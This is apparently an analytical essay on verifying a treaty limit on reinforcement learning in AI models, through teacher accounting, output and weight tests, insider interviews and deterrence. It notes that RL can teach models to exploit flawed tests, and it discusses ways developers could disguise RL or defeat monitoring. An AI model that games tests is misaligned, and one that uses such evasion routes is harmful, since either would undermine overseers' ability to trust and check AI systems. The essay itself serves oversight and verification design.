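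The parties could allow only web text from before chatbots became common. This limit would be simple to check, but the models would lack information about recent events. A better rule would permit model-written pages that are gathered in a broad collection of the web, provided the developer doesn't seek them out or repeat them in training more often than other pages. An inspector could check for repetition in the training transcript. The rule would still allow model-written text that somebody published so that it would be collected.

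### Counting a teacher's RL against the student

The agreement needs a rule for what happens once an inspector has identified the teacher models. One option is to add the RL used to train a teacher to the student's own RL total.

Counting the teacher's RL in proportion to the teacher's share of the student's training text would make the rule useless. The 2 million tokens from GPT-OSS would be about one part in 7 million of a pretraining run as large as the K2 Team's, so almost none of the teacher's RL would count toward the student, despite the student's large gain in mathematics.

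Counting all of the teacher's RL would close that gap. Any cap low enough to forbid R1-Zero would then also forbid the six students that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. But a developer who used R1 only to translate a few documents would have just as much RL added to their total. Exempting small amounts of text would help, but the limit would have to be very low. In one experiment by Rawat and colleagues, 32 examples were enough to identify the teacher, although the student may have picked up only a recognisable style and not a useful skill.

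Adding up the totals for several teachers can count the same training run twice, because teachers may share ancestors. Suppose the cap is 100 billion scored tokens. Teacher A went through one run of 40 billion and another of 30 billion. Teacher B started from the same first run and then went through a separate run of 25 billion. Adding the teachers' totals gives 70 + 65 = 135 billion, which is over the cap. Counting each run once gives 40 + 30 + 25 = 95 billion, which is under it. The second method is more accurate, but the inspector needs to know every run behind each teacher.

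The tree will usually be incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much RL they use, so a developer who fine-tunes on their models' output can't calculate how much RL its model inherits. The safe default is to treat an unknown teacher as over the cap. That would exclude many current models, including Astra, whose synthetic data came partly from earlier GPT models, and Arcee's Trinity Large, which learned partly from stronger teachers.

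The most practical version is probably a list of approved teachers. Inspectors would audit a model once, confirm that its RL was within the cap, and let any developer train on its output without further calculation. Models from before the agreement could go on the list only if the parties chose to accept their training history. Small developers would bear much of the burden, because they often can't afford to produce their own data and would lose access to the best teachers. The owners of approved models would also gain considerable market power.

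A faithful copy of a dangerous planner would probably still be dangerous, even if the copy was trained only to predict text and never received a reward. It is therefore reasonable to count the teacher's RL until there is evidence that distillation transfers the skill without the danger.

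## Testing the finished model for signs of reinforcement learning

An inspector who can't rely on a developer's records can still examine the model itself. Models trained with RL tend to differ from models that learned by imitation, both in how they answer questions and in how training changed their weights. But most of the researchers who reported these differences already knew how each model was trained. An inspector has to infer that history from measurements, without falsely accusing too many developers.

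Which tests are possible depends on the tester's access to the model. Some only involve asking it questions, which anyone with an account can do. Others need the probability that the model gives each token, or the weights themselves. The most informative tests compare the weights with an earlier checkpoint, which perhaps only the developer has.

### Tests that need only questions

The best-known behavioural sign appears when a model gets many attempts at the same problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

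Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, the model solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the RL model averages 30% and the base model 3%. With 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so it averages 96%. The RL model can't average more than 50%.

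Yue and colleagues found this crossover on six mathematics benchmarks, using models from the Qwen and Llama families with 7 to 32 billion weights, and also on programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the model's success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

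Yue and colleagues observed this in known pairs of models but did not test it as a way to detect RL. The pattern also has exceptions. Ordinary RL can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of training tasks can get around this and extend what the model can solve. RL also left the K2 Team's expert model for office work with fewer tasks that it failed on every attempt, so an inspector looking for narrowing would have cleared that model.

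RL also tends to make a model's answers less varied. To check whether this explained the crossover, Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. The RL model improved slightly over many attempts but still trailed the base model.

Loss of variety is more useful for finding out whether a developer used a particular task in RL. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which the tester asks a model the same question several times and compares the structure of the answers. The model's reasoning varies less on questions from its RL training set than on unfamiliar ones. The test requires only the text of the answers.

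For this test, an inspector would need a list of suspected tasks and a set of similar tasks written after training ended, which the developer can't have used. The inspector would also need to know what results the test gives on problems that the model learned by imitation. The test could work well for checking a declaration. If a developer claims to have used RL only to improve a model's tone, but the model's answers to old competition problems are suspiciously uniform, the inspector has good reason to demand the rollout logs.

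Hard-to-read reasoning is another possible sign of RL. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was often difficult to follow, presumably because the model was rewarded for its results and not for readability. DeepSeek then trained R1 to write more readably. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to do this, so readable reasoning is very weak evidence that a model was trained without RL.

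An inspector might also learn something by giving the model programming tasks with flawed tests and counting how often it exploits the flaws. RL can teach a model to do this because it rewards whatever the scorer accepts, as in the faulty environments that got into Anthropic's training. A high rate would suggest training on automatic scores, but the model could have learned the behavior from a teacher model's solutions. A low rate wouldn't rule out RL, since the developer might have designed its environments carefully.

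### What the gpt-oss models revealed

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, so outsiders could try to infer how they were trained from their unprompted output. The blogger Abed K recounts in *What GPT-OSS20b Outputs Tell Us About Its Training and Behavior* that the researcher Jack Morris generated about 10 million responses from the smaller model. Morris reported a strong bias toward mathematics and code, even after general prompts, and argued that output on this scale gives a rough view of the training data.

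Abed K tried to repeat the experiment, mostly with single everyday words as prompts. The prompt "Pasta" produced code for a graphical interface, and "Spirit" produced Java game objects. Abed K analysed only 10 outputs in detail.

The outputs may instead show mainly how the model behaves when its input is malformed. OpenAI trained the models to use a chat format called Harmony and warned that they wouldn't work properly without it. Abed K left it out and thinks Morris probably did too. When Abed K used the same model with the proper format to label text, it worked well.

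Even if the bias is real, it is better evidence of what the model was trained on than of how it was trained. A model could acquire it through RL on mathematics and code, by imitating another model's solutions, or from pretraining data that contains a lot of code. OpenAI's account doesn't rule out any of the three. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) attributes the models to "large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning", and *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions techniques informed by o3 and other internal models. *gpt-oss*, an OpenAI web page with the model card, puts the larger model's training at 2.1 million H100-hours. Without a breakdown of that total, nobody outside OpenAI can check a guess about how much of it was RL.

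### Tests that need output probabilities

Like the memorisation test for training transcripts, established tests for training data look for text that a model predicts unusually well. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains why these tests work poorly for RL. RL trains the model only on its own answers to a problem, so a published solution may be no more probable after training.

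*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in an experiment where the reward did not depend on the reference solution. RL on particular problems changed how the model behaved on them, but the usual probability tests did not become correspondingly better at identifying those problems. An inspector who runs only these tests could therefore miss the RL tasks.

*Detecting Data Contamination* proposes a test called Self-Critique that looks for falling entropy instead. Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token:

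entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. If two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy is 1 bit. If RL shifts them to 95% and 5%, it falls to 0.29 bits. Low entropy alone isn't strong evidence of RL, since entropy can also be low because a question is easy. Like the test for uniform reasoning, Self-Critique detects tasks used in training but doesn't classify a model's whole training history.

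Probabilities can also help an inspector compare a model with its base. Yue and colleagues gave a base model and its RL version two competition problems and sampled 16 answers per problem from each. The base model assigned the RL version's answers high probabilities, similar to those of its own most likely answers. This suggests a test to distinguish RL from imitation of an outside teacher, whose answers the base model may rate as less probable. But two problems are far too few to set a threshold, and fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers would presumably produce the same pattern.

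### Tests that need the weights

An inspector who has the weights can examine the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. Dai and colleagues trained simple classifiers called linear probes to tell from these numbers whether a text was in the training data. They measured the probes' accuracy as the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing would give 0.5.

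A probe on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 0.78 on pretraining text. On two sources in the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open model with published data, the best scores were 0.553 and 0.605. Those are weak results for data known to have been used in training. The probes also test for known texts rather than for RL.

An inspector could also train a copy of the model and watch how it responds. In an active data reconstruction attack, the tester uses RL to reward the copy for reconstructing suspected training texts, on the theory that a model can more easily reconstruct texts it has already trained on. Dai and colleagues tried this on a Tulu 2 model that they had fine-tuned on some of the problems in two mathematics collections. After the most effective version of the attack, the per-token probability of solutions the model had trained on, relative to those it hadn't, was about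 20% higher than in the original base model. This difference is useful, but the model had learned those problems by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find tasks used in RL.

Most other proposed signs in the weights describe a change, and an inspector can't measure a change without the starting point.

### Comparing the weights with an earlier checkpoint

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged (86% in DeepSeek's R1-Zero), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

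If the gap held for every model, detecting RL would be a matter of counting. But Mukherjee and colleagues also ran comparisons that separate the training algorithm from the source of the text:

| Method | Was the text close to what the model would write? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, repeated over several rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
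| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that preparation | No | About 7% |

Training left most weights unchanged whenever the text resembled the model's own output, regardless of the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that such text requires smaller adjustments because the model already assigns it a high probability.

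The count is partly useful for a rule based on outcome selection, because it detects expert iteration as well as conventional RL. But it doesn't show that anyone scored the text. Fine-tuning a model on a random sample of its own answers would probably leave a similar pattern, and DPO on machine-checked answers from another model might look like ordinary imitation.

### The dispute over number precision

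A more basic objection is that most of the weights appear unchanged only because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates that a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes.

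A stored weight of 0.02 changes only once its updates add up to about 0.00008. A typical RL step moves a weight by around 0.000003, so this would take about 26 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky studied five models with up to 7 billion weights and found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. RL tends to use smaller steps than supervised fine-tuning because larger steps make RL unstable.

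Other measurements support this explanation. In one RL run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of weights stayed the same after an update at 32-bit precision, compared with 97.57% in a 16-bit format and 99.93% in an 8-bit one. *RL's Razor* reports that doing the same RL training at 32-bit precision produced models that performed identically but no longer had a large share of unchanged weights.

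In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues corrected Mukherjee and colleagues' count of unchanged weights. The original count treated any weight that moved by 0.00001 or less as unchanged, so a tiny weight could double and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight. On newer models, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

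A threshold of 25% would classify all 15 of their comparisons correctly. But only three of those were supervised, and a threshold chosen after seeing the answers looks more accurate than it is. Zhu and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, removed most of the effect. A low count of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence that a developer did no RL.

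Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. RL also tended to leave unchanged the weights that contribute most to a layer's dominant patterns, while supervised fine-tuning changed them. The location of the changed weights could be a better sign of RL than their number, because it depends less on the storage format.

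Two papers from 2026 add possible signs of this kind. *Sparsity Curse* reports that supervised fine-tuning substantially changes the output head, the final layer that produces token probabilities, while RL rarely changes it. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* breaks the weight changes from RL into components and ranks them by size. The largest stands out, the next few shrink quickly, and the rest decline at a steady rate. The paper calls this pattern universal, but to use it, an inspector would also have to know how often it appears without RL.

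These studies were all designed to explain how training works, not to classify models of unknown origin, and their results don't fully agree. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread fairly evenly across layers, whereas *Sparsity Curse* reports that most of them are in the middle layers.

### Measuring drift in behaviour

*RL's Razor* proposes a different comparison with the starting model, based on how far its outputs have moved. For a given prompt:

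drift = average of log(old probability / new probability)

The drift, averaged over answers that the starting model would write, is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model chose evenly between two answers and the new model favours the first by 80% to 20%, the drift is 0.22. At 99% to 1%, it is 1.61.

The researchers trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When RL and supervised versions scored the same on the new task, the RL versions had drifted less and kept more of their earlier abilities. This is because RL only reweights answers the model already gives, while supervised examples can pull it toward answers it would never have given.

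But other training methods can also cause little drift. Training a model to imitate its own newly generated successful outputs produced about as little drift as GRPO. In a small experiment with images of digits, supervised training on carefully chosen labels preserved even more of the model's earlier knowledge than RL did. *TMS* (2026) presents a supervised method that keeps a language model about as close to its starting point as GRPO does.

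Later results make drift look even less reliable as a detector. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses another measure of drift and reports 0.01098 for RL, 0.01093 for a deliberately harsh form of supervised fine-tuning, and 0.01092 for on-policy distillation, in which a student writes the answers and a teacher corrects them. These values are too close to distinguish the three methods, though the experiment was small and used a light RL run.

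The choice of teacher also affects how much training changes a model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on a large Qwen model's answers caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, whose own answers were closer to the teacher's. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if a model learns from its own answers with a better-informed copy of itself as teacher, it will drift further than it would under RL. An inspector who found little drift could conclude that the training text suited the model, but not that the developer used RL.

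### How real training obscures the signs

Most of these studies compare small models before and after a single stage of training, but leading models go through several. Zhu and colleagues report data on Klear-Reasoner, a model with 8 billion weights, whose developers first fine-tuned a Qwen base model and then applied RL. The fine-tuning left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, while the RL left 69.5% unchanged from the fine-tuned version. An inspector who compared the final model with the base would find that nearly every weight had changed, and might conclude that the developers had used only imitation. To see signs of the RL, the inspector would need the checkpoint from between the two stages. The K2 Team's merged model would be even harder to analyze this way.

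Supervised training on an RL model's answers, a form of distillation, can carry over that model's style. In *RL's Razor*, a model trained this way matched the RL model's balance between learning and forgetting. Distillation's other effects differ from those of RL. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model could solve a wider range of problems after training, and fine-tuning on another model's text usually changes most of the weights. A test of writing style could therefore flag a distilled model for signs of RL when a test of weight changes would not. Both results would be accurate, and the inspector would then have to identify the model that produced the training answers.

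Further training can also remove the signs. Morris altered gpt-oss-20b so that it no longer shows reasoning behaviour and responds more like a base model, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b*. He did this as an outsider, within two weeks of the model's release. It isn't clear what traces remain in the weights, but someone who had only the altered model and judged it by its behaviour could easily get its training history wrong.

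Finally, the developer may withhold the base model or supply a false one. Comparing two checkpoints tests only the training between them, so finding no signs of RL means little if the declared base model had already been through RL. The inspector needs evidence that the base model came from pretraining, such as a hash that the developer submitted when the checkpoint was made and a replay of the training before and after it. The strongest tests of the finished model therefore depend on the training records that the inspector is trying to check.

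### Estimating how much RL a developer used

A quantity limit requires an estimate of scored tokens or computation, but the studies described here show only trends. As Yue and colleagues continued RL, the number of tasks a model could solve over many attempts fell. Dai and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others in which tasks used in RL became easier to detect as training went on. These results suggest that more RL leaves a stronger mark, but they don't show how to calculate the amount of RL from that mark.

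Zhu and colleagues measured weight changes in five reinforcement learning (RL) models that all started from the same distilled Qwen model. Two versions of ProRL, a project known for long RL runs, left 36% and 38% of weights unchanged, while the other three models left 46% to 54% unchanged. An inspector might therefore be able to tell a long RL run from a short one when both start from the same model.

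The relationship between the amount of RL and the share of weights left unchanged does not hold across different models. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one RL run in which the unchanged share gradually fell and then levelled off near 80%. R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and still had 86% unchanged. The learning rate, the numerical precision and the starting model can all affect this share more than the amount of training does. Even a perfect measure of the RL that shaped the weights would miss attempts that the developer generated and scored but never used, which a sensible cap would also count.

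### The validation study that inspectors need

An inspector can't responsibly act on any of these signs without knowing its error rate. Measuring that rate would take a dedicated study with three features that the research described here lacks.

It would need matched models of known history. An independent laboratory could start from several base models and train each in different ways:

- imitation of human text only
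- imitation of a teacher that learned through RL
- repeated fine-tuning on the model's own successes
- conventional RL in several amounts, some of them below a proposed cap
- RL followed by more fine-tuning or by merging

The models in each group should reach similar scores. Otherwise a tester could guess that the most capable one had the most RL. The set should also include models that had no RL but are likely to look as if they did, such as one trained on its own unscored answers.

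The testers would have to fix their methods and thresholds in advance and receive the models without labels. For each model, they would state whether it had been through RL and how much, or say that they couldn't tell. Separate teams would have different levels of access: questions only, probabilities, weights, and weights plus a starting checkpoint. Negotiators could then see how much each additional level of access improves accuracy.

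The study would also need a separate team that tries to make RL-trained models pass as models trained without RL while keeping their skills. The organisers would report results for these models separately. This team is needed because the classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's power-monitoring experiments did much worse on the hardest disguises it hadn't seen before, and we can't assume that tests of finished models would do better.

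The number of models needed to validate the test depends on how rare errors must be. If testers examine 59 compliant models and raise no false alarms, the organisers can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 models, again with no false alarms. These figures assume that the models are independent, so testers would need more if some models share a base.

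This is practical at small scale. Fifty-nine RL runs like the one for *Glasseek*'s search agent, which has 9 billion weights, would take around 91,000 GPU-hours, less than the single run that trained R1-Zero. Fifty-nine runs the size of R1-Zero would take 6 million GPU-hours, about twice what DeepSeek needed to train V3.

Small models might not be a good guide to large ones, however. Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger models within the same family tended to keep more of their weights unchanged, so a threshold that works at 9 billion weights could fail at several hundred billion. Frontier developers would have to contribute some of their own models, with every intermediate checkpoint and a full account of the RL, before anyone could know how well the tests work on the models an agreement is most likely to cover.

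## Insiders, interviews and the final finding

Even a perfect audit can leave inspectors unsure whether engineers or a model wrote the programs in a fine-tuning dataset. Somebody at the company probably knows, because employees built the tasks, wrote the tests and chose which programs to keep. Outside suppliers may also have sold them some of the material. Governments could start questioning these people sooner than they could monitor chips, because interviews require no new technology, but whether they would get honest answers is much less certain.

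### Who would know

Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe depend mainly on people: whistleblower schemes, interviews and national intelligence. These work because it is hard to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 on Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. The lists probably leave out others who could notice a violation, such as data-centre staff and suppliers' employees.

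Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. In 2025, David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Inspectors could know most of these people by name and notice when several changed jobs at once. But if so few people are needed to develop a frontier model, a violation may also need few accomplices.

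Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about violations in general. For a rule on RL, these would probably be the most useful sources:

| Source | What inspectors could learn | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who build task environments | Which tasks a model practised, and how long they were | The engineers may not know which model used their work |
| Authors of tests and graders | What earned a high score | Companies also use tests and graders for evaluation |
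| Staff who run training | Whether scored attempts went into the updates | A small team chosen for its loyalty |
| Data buyers and outside suppliers | Who wrote a dataset, and how much text they rejected | Pressure from the same government |
| Embedded evaluators | Teams and projects missing from the declaration | Work at another site |
| Intelligence services | Hidden facilities and internal messages | Sources they can't reveal |
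| Purchase records | Orders for practice tasks, grading services and chips | Work done in-house, or shell companies |

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 87% if 100 people know (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but less than 10% if five do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists secrecy and small organisations as ways to defeat whistleblowing. RL on an existing model could plausibly need only a small team, and a government that wanted to cheat would vet its members.

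If nobody reports a violation, that is also evidence that none occurred, and the evidence is stronger when more people would have known. If inspectors thought there was a 10% chance of a violation, and none of the 100 people who would have known reported one, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. If only five people would have known, it would fall only to 9%. An honest developer therefore has a reason to let inspectors talk to as many of its staff as possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, similarly describes whistleblower protections as a way for employees to support their employer's claims credibly.

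However, employees can report only what they have noticed. At Anthropic and OpenAI, errors exposed models' reasoning to graders, and nobody could have blown the whistle until someone at those companies found the errors.

### Getting people to talk

Financial regulators have shown that rewards can lead insiders to report wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a case that Wasil and colleagues cite, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The company paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million in total.

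Reporting one's own government to a rival is very different from reporting a bank to one's own government, and Scher and colleagues accept that rewards for doing so might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the allegation independently.

A potential whistleblower also needs a safe way to reach the inspectors. Encrypted messages give little protection to someone whose computer and office are under surveillance. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits in person:

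1. The developer sends relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. Every visit lasts the same time, so nobody can identify a whistleblower by a long stay.
2. Each employee reads the company's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. The inspectors see only a hash, which lets them check that the company made the same declarations elsewhere.
3. The employee says whether the declarations are accurate and answers questions from an agreed list. Afterwards, the company can ask its staff whether the inspectors pressed them for trade secrets.

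The second step is useful because an employee who knows of no violation may still spot a false statement. For example, an engineer who wrote tests for programming exercises might recognize as false a claim that the company collected all its solutions from human contractors. The developer could send impostors or leave out the people who know most, but inspectors can check the group against publications and social media, and ask its members questions that people in their jobs should be able to answer.

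Interviews can also reveal what an employee meant to hide. If two engineers interviewed separately give different origins for the same dataset, inspectors have a reason to examine it. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose because governments could abuse them.

The MIRI draft treaty would let the United States and China interview researchers, and would let the researcher's home state oversee the interview. Oversight protects against misconduct by the interviewer, but it makes the interview much less useful, because an engineer is unlikely to accuse a government while one of its officials is listening. Private interviews would work better for verification, although states might be reluctant to accept them.

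The draft does more to protect people after they report. It would make retaliation a violation of the treaty, cancel non-disclosure agreements that prevent reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A 1949 law similarly let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 US law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. But asylum helps only those who can leave, and a state that suspects an employee may stop the whole family at the border.

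Insiders' loyalty may affect whether they report a violation as much as fear does. Scher and colleagues hope that researchers on a secret project would report it because they worry about superintelligence themselves. Researchers seem more likely to report an openly reckless project than a breach of a limit on the amount of RL, which many engineers might regard as a technicality.

### Evaluators, intelligence and invoices

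Embedded evaluators can spot violations themselves, without waiting for someone to come forward. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the MIRI draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, though not to enforce a rule on training methods. An evaluator who worked in the building every day would have a good chance of noticing a large group of people making practice tasks for a model that the developer claimed was trained without them.

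Intelligence services can gather evidence in places evaluators are not allowed to enter. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, where intelligence led the IAEA to call for a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show how a model learned, so checking compliance with a rule on RL would depend more on human sources and intercepted files. Agencies would often refuse to reveal those sources, and other governments would then have to take an accusation on trust.

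Purchase records could provide evidence that is easier to share. Wasil and colleagues propose using customs and banking data to track AI chips. They cite a case where a bank's suspicious activity report uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. The same approach could cover orders for practice tasks, or bills from another company whose model graded answers. A developer can forge an invoice, but the supplier has its own copy, and staff at both companies may know what the order was for.

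The technical checks are also harder to defeat because tampering with a monitoring device or a chip takes specialists, who might report it. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought the United States had only 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students. Inspectors could give many of them a chance to report if someone planning to cheat had approached them.

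This advantage may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, data-centre workers and overseers. They also suggest requiring developers to train the AIs that do this engineering to report violations. A developer could remove that behaviour, but the person who removed it could become a witness.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model only by imitation. Its compute accounts add up, and every part of the training transcript that inspectors replay gives the declared weights. But the developer can't establish where one fine-tuning dataset came from. A test of the finished model then gives a positive result for RL. The case and all its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the error rates of such tests on models of unknown origin.

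The clean accounts and replays make it unlikely that the developer did much conventional RL on its own chips, but they reveal much less about the dataset. If a supplier generated many attempts on its own machines and sold only the successful ones, the developer's accounts would still balance and every replay would match.

Suppose that inspectors weigh all this before the model test and estimate the chance of a violation at 10%. The test flags 80% of violators and 4% of compliant models. Among 1,000 developers in the same position:

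- 100 would be violators, and the test would flag 80 of them.
- 900 would be compliant, and the test would flag 36 of them.
- The test would therefore flag 116 developers in all, and 80 / 116, or 69%, would be violators.

A positive result raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 69%, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation. If inspectors publicly condemned all 116 developers with positive results, they would be wrong about 36 of them.

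The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same result would have raised the chance to only 17% if the inspectors had started at 1%, but to 90% if they had started at 30%. Two governments could agree on every measurement and still disagree about guilt because one trusted the developer more beforehand.

If a second test of a different form had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, another positive result would raise the chance to 98%. But both tests may measure the same trait. For example, a test for unchanged weights and a test for low drift could both flag an innocent developer who had trained a model on its own unscored answers.

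If the second test flags 95% of the violators and 90% of the compliant developers that failed the first, then 76 of the 80 violators and about 32 of the 36 compliant developers fail both tests. The chance that a developer that fails both has committed a violation rises only to 70%.

Inspectors would learn more by tracing the dataset. They could ask the supplier for its contracts, generation logs and rejected text, and separately interview the person who placed the order. Suppose this inquiry shows a permitted origin for 90% of compliant developers, but also for 10% of violators, whose suppliers have falsified their records. Its result would then make a large difference either way:

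| Evidence after the first positive test | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 69% |
| Second positive test of the same trait | 70% |
| Second positive test with unrelated errors | 98% |
| Supplier's records show a permitted origin | 20% |
| Supplier's records don't show a permitted origin | 95% |

Even at 95%, inspectors would not know what the developer did. The data might have come from a model trained with RL, from repeated filtering of the developer's own attempts, or from a harmless source that the supplier failed to document. A well-drafted agreement would make it a separate violation to train on data without a recorded origin. Inspectors could then make a finding they can prove, without claiming that RL took place.

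### Deterring a party that must stay hidden

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation if the risk of exposure deters cheating. Aumann and Lindell formalised this idea in cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Their covert adversary is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Their security guarantee includes a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that honest parties detect an attempt to cheat.

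One of their protocols relies on random checks. One party prepares two copies of an encrypted program, and the other opens one at random to inspect it. If one copy is dishonest, the inspection catches it half the time. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance of detection rises to 90%. A developer that falsifies part of a training transcript takes a similar risk when inspectors choose which segments to replay.

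The temptation to cheat can be written as a simple comparison. Let q be the probability of detection, G the gain from a successful violation and L the loss from exposure. Cheating pays, on average, if:

(1 − q) × G > q × L

To deter cheating, the loss from being caught has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating undetected if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least nine times as large if the chance is 10%. Aumann and Lindell write of embarrassment and damaged reputations, but those might not deter a government that expects a lasting lead in AI. They explicitly allow for an adversary that weighs the risk against the benefit and cheats anyway.

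False alarms weaken this deterrent. Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, honest parties announce that someone cheated only if that party did. Neither a statistical test of a finished model nor a classifier that reads power use can guarantee that. Readers of Cankaya's draft warned that frequent false alarms could also lead inspectors to ignore anomalies. A violator might then keep each anomaly small enough to pass for a fault.

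By the formula, if a check flags 80% of violations and inspectors always follow up successfully, a loss of a quarter of G is enough to deter cheating. If they follow up only one alarm in four, the effective chance of detection falls to 20% and the loss has to be four times G. False alarms can therefore undo most of the benefit of an accurate test if there are too many to follow up.

Inspectors could limit the damage by briefly checking every alarm and choosing some at random for a full investigation, so that a developer could never count on an excuse working. They should also keep a record of alarms that seemed innocent at the time. If a test flags 4% of compliant models, the chance that it flags at least five of one honest developer's 20 models is about one in 1,000, provided the errors are independent. The errors may well be related, since a developer might use the same harmless but unusual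 method on all its models, but that many flags would still justify looking for a common cause.

### From a query to a finding

An agreement needs agreed steps between an alarm and an accusation. Combining the procedures in Baker and colleagues' report with those in the MIRI draft would give a sequence like this:

1. **Query.** A state asks for an explanation. Under the MIRI draft, the other side must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters based this procedure, allows ten days.
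2. **Focused investigation.** Inspectors replay more of the suspect run, interview more of its staff and trace the disputed data. The extra work also costs the developer time, which gives it a reason to keep better records.
3. **Closer access.** If automated checks that release only a yes or no can't settle the matter, they release more detail. Inspectors may eventually read the code themselves.
4. **Challenge inspection.** Inspectors approved by both sides visit a suspected site. The state must let them in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and until then officials may search people and vehicles that leave.
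5. **Formal finding.** The treaty's governing council decides whether a violation took place. It can order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off some of its chips while they investigate. Baker and colleagues describe this as a costly measure for extreme cases. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to stop a state from committing many small violations that nobody can prove but that add up to a large one.

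In the invented case, inspectors would move from the query to the focused investigation after the positive model test. If the supplier's records showed a permitted origin, inspectors could reasonably stop there and note the result. If the supplier had no records, inspectors could find that the developer had broken the record-keeping rule and keep investigating the more serious charge.

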